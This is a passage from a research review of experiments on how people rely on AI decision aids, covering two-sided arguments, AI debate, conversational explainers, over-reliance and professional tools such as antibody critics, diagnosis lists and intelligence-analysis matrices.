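Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the AI was right. Both differences were statistically significant. As in the house-price calculation, they cancel out when the AI is right 21 / (21 + 14) = 60% of the time. This AI was right more often than that, so people were less accurate overall with the two-sided arguments, at roughly 69% compared with 74%. People given the passages were 73% accurate but needed about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with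 one minute for the one-sided explanation.

Even when the AI was wrong, 56% accuracy is only slightly better than chance and close to the 49% people reached without help. The second argument seems to have mostly undone the harm of a misleading explanation, without helping people much to find the right answer.

### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, is the largest recent test of evidence in fact-checking. The researchers showed 208 people eight claims each from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that people could open on the same screen. The model was wrong about half the claims. One group also got reasons for the verdict, and another got reasons for the model's uncertainty, which pointed out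 where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The reasons for uncertainty were the closest the experiment came to showing both sides.

In a pilot, people who had to judge whether claims were true read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore changed the question, giving people five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

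| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Appropriate choices (implied) | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 70% | 55% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 68% | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 69% | 83% |

(An appropriate choice means using a right verdict or asking for more research on a wrong one.)

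The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But people without an explanation were much more likely to open both documents for every claim, so the explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. This is far more than in earlier experiments with links to outside websites, where people clicked 7% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped, though people also had few claims to judge and little else to do.

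Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence lets people evaluate an AI's output well whatever explanation comes with it. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had the evidence. Its 36% rate of using wrong verdicts also can't be compared directly with the 65% of people who followed wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Si's participants had to say that the AI was mistaken, while Warren's could ask for more research without penalty. In practice, a loan officer who requested more research on every doubtful file would soon have a backlog.

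### Letting the two sides answer each other

Showing two arguments side by side leaves no room for back-and-forth. In one pair about a baseball manager, ChatGPT wrote in the argument for the claim that he ranked third in history for wins. In the argument against it, ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranked fifth and that third was wrong. Some readers still believed the first argument, which didn't have to include a response to this correction.

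In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a person judges between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this format in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which they assign to argue for the right answer about half the time and a wrong one otherwise.

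In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. GPT-4o acted as both the debaters and the adviser. It had reference sources to cite in both roles, and people could ask it questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with an adviser.

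Debate helped mainly by leading people to change fewer right answers to wrong ones. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Debate was not significantly better at getting people to change wrong answers to right ones.

The comparison also depends heavily on how accurate the adviser is. The published results imply that people were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who was right, and 37% after hearing one who was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would do better with it than with debate as long as it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate compares well with an adviser that argues for a random side, but few banks or hospitals would buy such an adviser.

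Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read one debate, a statistically significant increase. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

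This is encouraging, since one might expect a better model to argue better for the false side. But the debate group started well below chance, so a debate that only made people unsure enough to guess would have raised their score to 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and at that size the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be luck. People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% overall.

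*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. The study tested 192 people on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right about three questions in four, and participants knew it was usually right. Everyone could chat with the AI before settling on an answer, and half first read its arguments for both options. Those who read the arguments ended up 73% correct and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. Accepting the AI's first answer every time would have given 75%.

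The arguments made people significantly more accurate when the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that test. They also made people's stated probabilities less accurate, so people had a poorer idea of when they were right. The average Brier score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 (lower is better).

Debate is also slow. The COVID-19 sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, so forty loan files would take more than seven hours at that rate.

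### Equal space for unequal cases

In the experiments where a language model wrote arguments for both sides, people did better on the questions the model got wrong. Two-sided arguments can therefore protect readers from an AI's confident mistakes. But they do so by weakening the AI's influence, and that influence is useful when the AI is right.

Suppose a language model writes 100 words for lending and 100 words against for each of two loan applicants. The bank's model gives one applicant a 38% chance of approval and the other 3%. If the arguments are all equally well written, both cases will look close to a loan officer. A numerical display would show totals of −0.5 and about −3.5 in log-odds, so she could see that only the 38% case was close. Giving both sides equal space hides that difference. This is false balance, a familiar complaint about news reports that give a fringe view as much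 time as a well-supported one.

One of the uncertainty explanations in the 2026 fact-checking experiment shows how a weak case can gain an extra point. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One document had a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation listed the headline as evidence against the claim, then listed a few words from the same headline as agreeing with the claim, because they resembled its wording. The similar wording may have made the language model less certain, but it is worthless as evidence about windmills. The explanation still presented it as a numbered point with the same weight as the valid one.

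A language model's failure to argue for one side can be informative. Si and colleagues found that in about 27% of the explanations people gave for their choices, they had noticed that both of ChatGPT's arguments supported the same answer. Sometimes ChatGPT had declared a claim true when the researchers had asked it why the claim was false. Newer models are probably better at arguing for whichever side a prompt requests, and Carro and colleagues instructed theirs to stick to their assigned positions so that they would not drift into agreement. This keeps the debate two-sided but removes a clue that the ChatGPT readers found useful. A decision aid could keep the clue by letting the model report when it finds no good argument for an option.

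Showing people arguments for and against a claim also can't supply a fact missing from both. ChatGPT wrote both arguments from the same ten passages, and for 18.5% of the claims those passages lacked information needed to judge them. Its one-sided verdicts were right 68% of the time on those claims and 80% of the time on the rest, and people also did worse on the claims with missing information. A debate between two copies of one model has the same problem.

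### Sources people can check

A common reply is that readers need sources more than arguments on both sides. A source can contain a fact that both arguments left out, and readers can check a quotation against it without judging which argument sounds better. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

There is some support for this. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Adding sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. People also spent longer on the task, especially when the answer was wrong. But as Warren and colleagues point out, the researchers had checked that the sources were correct, and people clicked on them only 22–28% of the time. Some of the benefit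 may have come from seeing a respectable name. In ordinary use, the system that wrote a mistaken answer also picks its sources, and may pick ones that share the mistake.

Sources helped less in other experiments. In the one by Si and colleagues, people who had the passages as well as the AI's verdict were right only 43% of the time when the verdict was wrong, not significantly better than the 35% without the passages. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they had apparently read the passages. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones. Searching for support is easy once someone has an answer in mind, which is the fixation that worries Miller.

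Readers can also misjudge a source. Warren and colleagues removed website names from their documents and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to work out where it came from, and took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

The COVID-19 experiment is the best evidence that an opposing argument adds something sources don't, because people did better with a debate than with a single adviser, even though the adviser could also cite sources. The result would be more convincing if the adviser had been right as often as a real decision aid. On present evidence, sources that are independent of the AI and open on the same screen seem a better first addition than a second argument, because they can bring in new facts. An opposing argument is worth adding when the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are especially serious.

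Neither would let the loan officer check whether the applicant will repay. If a language model writes that the applicant's location "raises some concern", she can't tell how much location affected the decision unless the −0.7 appears next to the sentence.

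## Do follow-up questions improve understanding and reliance?

A loan officer who reads only that an applicant's location "raises some concern" can ask how much it counted, and a good answer gives her the figure, −0.7. She may then want to judge whether a model that uses postcodes this way is any good, and she still has to decide whether to lend. A dialogue could help her find the fact without helping with the judgement or the decision, and most experiments have tested only one of these three tasks. So far, the results are best for finding facts about a model and worst for making decisions.

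### Finding facts about a model

TalkToModel, the explainer that turns typed questions into commands, did very well in its own user study. Slack and colleagues compared it with explainerdashboard, a popular point-and-click tool with similar functions. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals (listed as graduate students in the tables). Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a particular patient. Participants could also choose "Could not determine".

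| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 75% | 86% | 74% | 94% |
| Correct, of the answers given | 66% | 92% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions (implied) | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard, and both groups were significantly faster with TalkToModel. More than 80% of each group found it easier to use. For future use, 73% of the healthcare workers preferred TalkToModel, but only seven of the 13 professionals (54%) did, even though every answer they gave with it was correct. One professional would almost always rather look at the data and reach a conclusion than get an answer within seconds.

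These differences are large, but much of the benefit came from not having to find the right screen. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, people had to open the correct tab, select the patient and rank the features themselves. Both tools could supply the answer to every question, and participants didn't have to decide whether a patient had diabetes or whether to believe the model. The benefit also depends on how accurately the system interprets what people type, and TalkToModel's original language components did poorly with lay users in the later test by Nguyen and colleagues.

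A much smaller comparison had no clear winner. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds a chat tool and a dashboard, both offering the same explanations of a model that predicts heart disease. Participants found the chat easier to start with and better at keeping to one patient. The dashboard let them see the overall pattern and the individual case together, and made it easier to tell the model from the tool explaining it. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two. The study is too small to overturn the TalkToModel result, but some of TalkToModel's advantage may have come from the particular dashboard it was compared with.

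### Judging whether a model is any good

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, gave 120 university students and staff a task that required them to understand what facts about a model implied, which is harder than looking them up. Participants saw five pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically, with an explanation of each classifier's answer. They had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. Since the labels were the same, they could compare the classifiers only by their explanations. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the best choice was the classifier that relied on the cat's head and body and ignored the background.

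Half of the participants then spent about 15 minutes asking questions about an explanation in a chat window. They believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert wrote the answers. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the explanation alone. Everyone then repeated the task and the ratings. Some participants saw LIME explanations, which outlined the parts of the picture that mattered, and others saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

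| Explanation and activity | Picked the best classifier | Felt understanding (1–7) | Perceived usefulness (1–7) | Trust in the explanation method (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.0 → 5.3 | 5.1 → 5.9 | 4.2 → 4.9 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.6 → 4.6 | 5.7 → 5.3 | 4.4 → 4.4 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.2 → 5.4 | 5.5 → 6.1 | 4.4 → 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.1 → 4.4 | 5.6 → 5.5 | 4.2 → 4.4 |

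All three measures of whether people accepted the explanations rose after a conversation: usefulness, ease of use, and willingness to use them again.

The conversations show why questions can help. Several people thought that a heatmap showed actual heat, and that the classifier recognised animals by their temperature. One asked how this could work with a photograph, since the animal in it gives off no heat. An expert can correct that belief in a sentence, whereas looking at the same heatmap for another fifteen minutes is unlikely to correct it.

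The experiment is good evidence that expert answers improve people's judgement of a model, but weaker evidence that dialogue itself helps. The readers had no new material, so a page of well-chosen notes might have worked just as well. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately picked pictures for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations, so people were right to trust the explanations. The experiment did not test whether they would also have trusted misleading ones.

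The later experiment by Zhang and colleagues replaced the expert with real chatbots. Twenty people talked to LLaVA-1.5, twenty talked to EMCEE, a version with extra training, and twenty only read. Averaged over four explanation methods, correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with LLaVA-1.5, and from 45% to 47% with reading. On LIME and Grad-CAM, which both experiments used, EMCEE's users improved by 16 and 12 percentage points, about as much as people who talked to the human expert. With five people per chatbot and method, this is only weak evidence that a chatbot can do the expert's job.

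The LLaVA-1.5 result is more worrying. Although the model made frequent factual errors, its users' felt understanding rose by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, about 60% of the 1.3-point gain for EMCEE's users. Their gain in correct choices was less than 40% of the gain for EMCEE's users.

### Deciding on a loan

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested the decisions of 306 people recruited online, using a task similar to the loan case. Participants read 11 facts about each of ten applicants and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their decision. The AI was correct for seven of the ten applicants.

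One group got only the recommendation. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the AI's answer. They did this in one of four ways:

- a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation
- a conversation in which people picked questions from a menu
- a similar menu that steered people towards the three facts they had relied on in their own first decision
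- a chat with an agent based on GPT-4, which accepted any typed question and also suggested five.

| Help | Correct final decisions | Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Average minutes for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu conversation | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
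| Steered menu conversation | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the AI's 70%. All four ways of exploring explanations made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong, which is over-reliance. The language-model agent led to significantly more over-reliance than the dashboard. Only the menu conversation made people significantly more likely to correct their own mistakes than the recommendation alone did, and that result (p = 0.026) does not meet the stricter cut-off of 0.0125 that He and colleagues set because they were testing several hypotheses.

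The figures for keeping a right answer are probably too low. In the group with only a recommendation, they imply that people switched to the AI's answer 43% of the time when it was wrong, and they switched 35% of the time when it was right. But they switched in only 31% of all their disagreements with the AI, which is lower than both. People who never had a right answer contradicted by the AI may have been counted as zero. Everyone made a first decision before seeing the AI's answer, so this should affect all the groups roughly equally, and the differences between them are probably still meaningful.

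Like Miller's evaluative AI, the steered menu directed people to evidence about their own reasoning. But it also showed them the recommendation, so its failure to beat the ordinary menu is weak evidence about the effect of withholding the recommendation.

Perceived understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two menus. On one of three trust scales, which covers how understandable and predictable the AI seems, people with a dashboard or a menu scored higher than people with only a recommendation, but the dashboard and the menus did not differ significantly. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard.

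People who used the language-model agent scored significantly worse than the other explanation groups on an objective measure of understanding. The measure compares the three facts people named as most important to their decision with the facts that counted most for the AI. This is a questionable test of understanding, because an officer who knows the AI relies on credit history but prefers to go by income would score badly.

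### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper. He et al. suggest that this illusion caused the over-reliance in their experiment. In their account, people felt they understood the AI after exploring several explanations, so they trusted it when they should not have.

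He and colleagues inferred the illusion from how well people felt they understood the AI and how they behaved, rather than measuring it directly. The results give this inference some support. The better people felt they understood which facts mattered, the less often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (a correlation of −0.29, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Felt understanding had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05). But people who generally trust automated systems also reported more understanding and over-relied more, so a trusting disposition could explain part of the link between felt understanding and over-reliance.

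An illusion of understanding explains over-reliance least well in the group that used the language-model agent, although this group over-relied the most. The illusion should have raised both trust and confidence, but the group reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, and its confidence was not significantly higher. A simpler explanation may be that some users asked the agent for its opinion, with questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?", and took its agreement with the recommendation as a second opinion, even though the agent drew on the same model. The AI was also highly confident in two of its three mistakes, so the explanations may well have looked one-sided, like the deceptive evidence in the house-price experiment.

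A direct test would ask people how well they understand a model and then have them use that understanding, and the 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close. After a conversation, people who had seen LIME explanations rated their understanding at 5.3 out of 7 but picked the wrong classifier 47% of the time. People who had seen Grad-CAM explanations rated theirs at 5.4 and were wrong only 8% of the time. The LIME questions may have been harder, but if so, people's ratings barely reflected it.

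*Explanation Navigator* reports a 2026 interview study in which participants examined an explanation of an AI's decision about an applicant, questioned a conversational explainer, and then judged which questions the original explanation could answer by itself. Their judgments can show whether people read more into an explanation than it contains.

Felt understanding matters because it seems to increase trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to seven types of explanation chart raised felt understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.26 points. The analysis suggests that people trusted the charts more because they felt they understood them better. Fluent but incorrect text could presumably raise trust in the same way.

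### How understanding and over-reliance rise together

Over-reliance can increase even when people correctly understand the AI. Suppose an officer disagrees with the AI about 20 files, and the AI is right about 12 of them and she is right about the other eight. Before asking any questions, she defers to the AI half the time, regardless of who is right, so she corrects six mistakes and abandons four right answers. She then asks some questions, correctly learns how the AI weighs debt and tenure, finds this reasonable, and defers three-quarters of the time. Now she corrects nine mistakes and abandons six right answers.

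Her understanding has improved, and her net gain has gone from two files to three. But she also makes 50% more errors by following the AI. If the AI had been right about only eight of the 20 files, the same change would have increased her net loss from two files to three. What she learned made the AI seem more reasonable in general but didn't help her tell which of its answers were wrong.

The correlations in the loan experiment are consistent with this. People whose reasons matched the AI's made more correct decisions (a correlation of 0.33) but kept fewer of their own right answers when the AI was wrong (−0.30). Both correlations are partly built into the measure, since people who adopt the AI's reasons will tend to reach its conclusions.

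The officer can catch a particular mistake only if she knows something about the world that conflicts with what she learns about the model. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment around such conflicts in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. They asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. Some of the model's patterns were implausible, such as more rentals in strong winds, which most people know enough about cycling to doubt.

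Everyone saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions and practised on 16 cases with feedback. During practice, one group could question a chatbot with access to the model. The other had a fixed list of questions and answers on similar topics. Both groups then made predictions for new cases, with the charts but without the chatbot or the list.

Participants' predictions were more accurate than the model's, off by an average of 99 rentals compared with 121. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the model worked (guessing would give 20%) and 33% of the questions about where it went wrong (17% by guessing). Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the chatbot and the fixed list on any of these three measures.

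These results are preliminary, and with so few participants the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Every participant had some form of help, so the improvement over the model may have come from the charts, the feedback or common sense. Still, unlike the experiment with the human expert, this one compared the freedom to ask anything with a good set of written answers, and it found no measurable benefit from that freedom.

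### What dialogue costs and how much people ask

TalkToModel halved the time people needed, while the language-model agent in the loan experiment nearly tripled it. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this gap. Someone who wants a particular fact can find it faster by typing a question than by searching for it. A loan officer deciding on an application doesn't know in advance which fact she needs, so each answer adds reading and may prompt another question.

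The agent added 40 minutes over ten loans compared with the recommendation alone, or four minutes per loan. At that rate, forty files would take an extra two hours and 40 minutes. The dashboard added a little over one minute per loan. These figures include time spent learning each tool, so an experienced officer would be faster. People may also have spent some of the time waiting for the language model, which the agent called about 13 times per loan.

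The 61 users made moderate use of the agent, sending 1,946 messages, or about three per loan, including greetings and gibberish. But they had to see at least two different explanations before moving on, and few looked at more than three. A loan officer who could skip the conversation would probably ask fewer questions. In the bicycle experiment, where asking for help was optional, people made only modest use of it, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and could earn a bonus of up to £8 for accurate predictions.

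Designers' choices also affect what people ask. About 40% of the messages to the agent came from the five suggested questions. People using the menus looked up how a single fact generally affects creditworthiness about 14 times each, compared with fewer than four times for people using the agent. He and colleagues think this may be because the menus always listed the options in the same order, while the agent's suggestions appeared in random order. So if a bank put the question about postcodes at the bottom of a fixed menu, fewer people might choose it.

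*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports Kim and colleagues' finding that giving people explanations and sources with a language model's answer can make them less willing to ask follow-up questions. This reluctance is reasonable when the explanation already answers people's questions, but not when it leaves out something as important as the loan applicant's postcode.

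## Do these methods work for professionals?

Most experiments on evaluative AI and conversational explainers have used members of the public, who judged houses, incomes or loan applications online for a few pounds. Miller intends evaluative AI for experts making serious decisions. Experts might do better with it, because they have their own hypotheses and know things that aren't in the file, or worse, because they are busy and used to relying on their own judgement.

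A study of skin lesions in *Nature Medicine* gives reason not to assume that results from lay people apply to professionals. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed images with several kinds of help, including an AI's prediction alone and explanations written by a language model, and the explanations sometimes did more harm than good. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* states the other relevant point in its title. So a hospital can't predict how its own doctors would perform from the evaluative AI group's poor average score in Kornowicz's income experiment, or from the better results with house prices.

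Much of the evidence on professionals comes from other kinds of decision support that share features with evaluative AI. A new aid usually presents information in a new format and also gives users knowledge they didn't have. Only a comparison that gives users the same knowledge in both formats can show whether the new format helps.

### Software that criticises the user's plan

*Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes critiquing systems, in which the user first proposes a decision. The system then reviews it against the known circumstances of the case, points out risks, suggests improvements and indicates alternatives. Miller sketches a similar variation on evaluative AI, in which the software responds to the doctor's own diagnosis.

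The best-known test took place in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist has to find out which antibodies in the patient's blood might attack donated red cells. The work goes roughly like this:

1. She mixes the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells whose surface markers, called antigens, she knows.
2. If a sample carries an antigen and nothing reacts, the patient probably has no antibody to that antigen, so she crosses the antibody off her list.
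3. She continues until the antibodies left on the list explain all the reactions.

Suppose she decides that the patient has an antibody to an antigen called E, even though one sample that carries E did not react. After she gives that answer, a critic points out the sample that contradicts it, whereas a recommendation-driven system would have shown its own answer at the start.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who had a critic of this kind with technologists who had no decision support. Across four test cases, the group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005).

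*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain and colleagues, 1999) gives a fuller account. In the experiment, 32 technologists worked through four cases. Half of the technologists used the critic, and none of them reached a wrong diagnosis on the three cases that the system's knowledge covered. On the fourth case, where its knowledge was inadequate, some of them were wrong, but fewer than in the group without the critic.

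Designers of expert systems worry about brittleness, the tendency to fail badly on cases just outside those they planned for. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (2020) compares how alternative designs for antibody software handle this problem. The crossing-off rule, for example, fails when an antibody is too weak to react with every sample that carries its antigen. Software that applied the rule automatically could cross off the right answer before anyone had considered it. A critic with the same flaw might not flag the mistake when a technologist made it, but it has the advantage of not making the mistake for her.

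The experiment does not show that criticism works better than a recommendation, because the control group had no help while the other group got both the critic's expert knowledge and its critical format. A system that named the right antibody might also have eliminated the errors on the three cases its knowledge covered. The case where the system's knowledge was inadequate is better evidence for the format, because a recommendation from the same system could easily have been wrong, but it is only one case.

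Antibody identification also suits a critic unusually well. Each objection refers to a particular sample that the technologist can check in seconds, so it meets Fok and Weld's standard of letting people verify the answer. A loan officer who proposes to refuse an applicant, however, usually hasn't broken a rule that software could detect. A critic could list the applicant's income and credit history as reasons to lend, but the officer would still have to judge how much they matter.

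### Lists of possible diagnoses

Programs that suggest lists of diagnoses are decades old. Friedman and colleagues (1999), in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation*, tested two of them, Iliad and Quick Medical Reference, on 216 people, split equally among medical students, residents and senior doctors on medical school faculties. For each of nine difficult cases, participants listed possible diagnoses alone, then revised the list after consulting one of the programs. The right diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. Students gained more than the senior doctors.

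The improvement was real but small, and some of it may have come from taking a second look, since nobody in the experiment revised a list without the software. The programs are long obsolete, but the finding that less experienced people gained more is still useful.

Language models produce much better lists of possible diagnoses. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors worked on each case, and both began by writing a list without help. One then used search engines and standard medical references, while the other could also use a language model adapted for diagnosis.

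| Who wrote the list | Right diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search and references | 44.4% |
| Doctors with search, references and the language model | 51.7% |
| The language model alone | 59.1% |

Over half of the improvement from 33.6% to 51.7% came with ordinary search, which suggests that the doctors mainly needed more information. The language model added another seven percentage points. But all the doctors wrote lists, so the experiment can't show whether a list works better than a single recommended diagnosis. Also, a doctor who includes the right disease in a list of ten may not treat the patient for it.

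The doctors who used the language model did worse than the model alone, so they must sometimes have left out a correct diagnosis that it could supply. Goh and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors written cases and the usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

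Everyone in that trial filled in a form that asked for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. This is close to the reasoning Miller wants to encourage. Both groups used the form, so the trial doesn't show whether the form helped. It does show that a doctor can list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, have a well-informed source available, and still not benefit much from that source.

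*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports more favourable results from a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and an AI system each gave an opinion, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone was 90% accurate.

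Comparing the 85% and 82% results helps to judge format because both groups had the same AI, and the difference was not significant. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion, a form of cognitive forcing, gave these professionals no measurable advantage. The much clearer gain over conventional resources could come from the AI's knowledge, from the comparison of opinions, or from both.

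Newer language models outperform the ones used in these trials. A better model would suggest the right diagnosis more often, so a doctor who rejected its suggestions as readily as before would reject more correct diagnoses.

### Filling in a matrix of evidence

Intelligence analysts have their own version of hypothesis-driven support, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting evidence for it. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and the evidence, and marks each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis don't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

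In an invented case, a foreign power station suddenly shuts down, and an analyst fills in this table:

| Evidence | Accident | Sabotage | Planned maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator gave no notice | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Repair crews arrived within an hour | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Police are questioning two contractors | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
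| Items against the hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The repair crews fit everything, so they don't help. Sabotage has nothing against it and comes out ahead.

The table treats every inconsistency as equally serious, though police might well question contractors after an accident too, and it has no place for base rates. Suppose accidents are 20 times as common as sabotage, and police question contractors twice as often after sabotage as after an accident. If the other two facts are equally likely either way, an accident is still ten times as likely as sabotage. A weight-of-evidence display would give the questioning a weight of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for sabotage over accident, and it would keep the base rate separate.

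Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to do a task with or without the method. The researchers knew the correct probabilities for the task, and they coded the written notes to see how the analysts had reasoned. Analysts who had learned the method didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

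This comparison is some of the best evidence about format, because both groups had the same facts. The group using the method also had extra training, which should, if anything, have helped it. The result counts against the idea that simply asking experts to compare hypotheses will improve their decisions.

It counts less against evaluative AI, which would calculate the strength of the evidence instead of leaving each cell to the analyst. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) supports this division of labour. In the study, analysts using the matrix were slightly less accurate than those without it, but better at judging which information was useful. The researchers then adjusted the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and averaged them across people. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%. People may therefore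 be quite good at judging evidence and still need help combining it, which is a problem for displays that show many separate weights without the total.

### Evaluative AI in a children's clinic

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) studied professionals using an AI system in their own workplace. They followed a Norwegian development team for 18 months while it built software to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the software on nine infants. The clinicians could see each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

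The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't tell them. The team then decided to show a prediction with no explanation and wait for questions. The clinicians' inability to answer is a reason for caution about interview studies in which practitioners describe the explainer they want.

The clinicians asked no questions about the first infant, because the software predicted a 1% risk and they agreed. It also predicted a 1% risk for the second infant, but this time they were slightly worried. One of them, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, to tell whether she and the model were "thinking alike".

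The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves. One clinician replayed a ten-second clip and pointed at the screen until her colleagues saw the sign she had noticed. Drawing on this, the developers made a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video. The third infant's overall risk was 8%, with a rise near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds, noticed a clenched fist, and reasoned that a clenched fist without other signs is usually a coincidence.

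The developers had expected requests for the technical explanations that methods such as SHAP produce. The clinicians instead wanted to check the prediction against their own assessment, and the graph let them do that. Sporsem and colleagues call this need an evaluative requirement, after Miller's framework.

The study's connection to Miller's proposal is fairly loose. The clinicians saw one overall prediction rather than evidence for and against several diagnoses, and they saw it after making up their minds, so the software worked more like a critic or a second opinion. The study supports letting experts inspect the material behind a prediction, but it doesn't test withholding the prediction.

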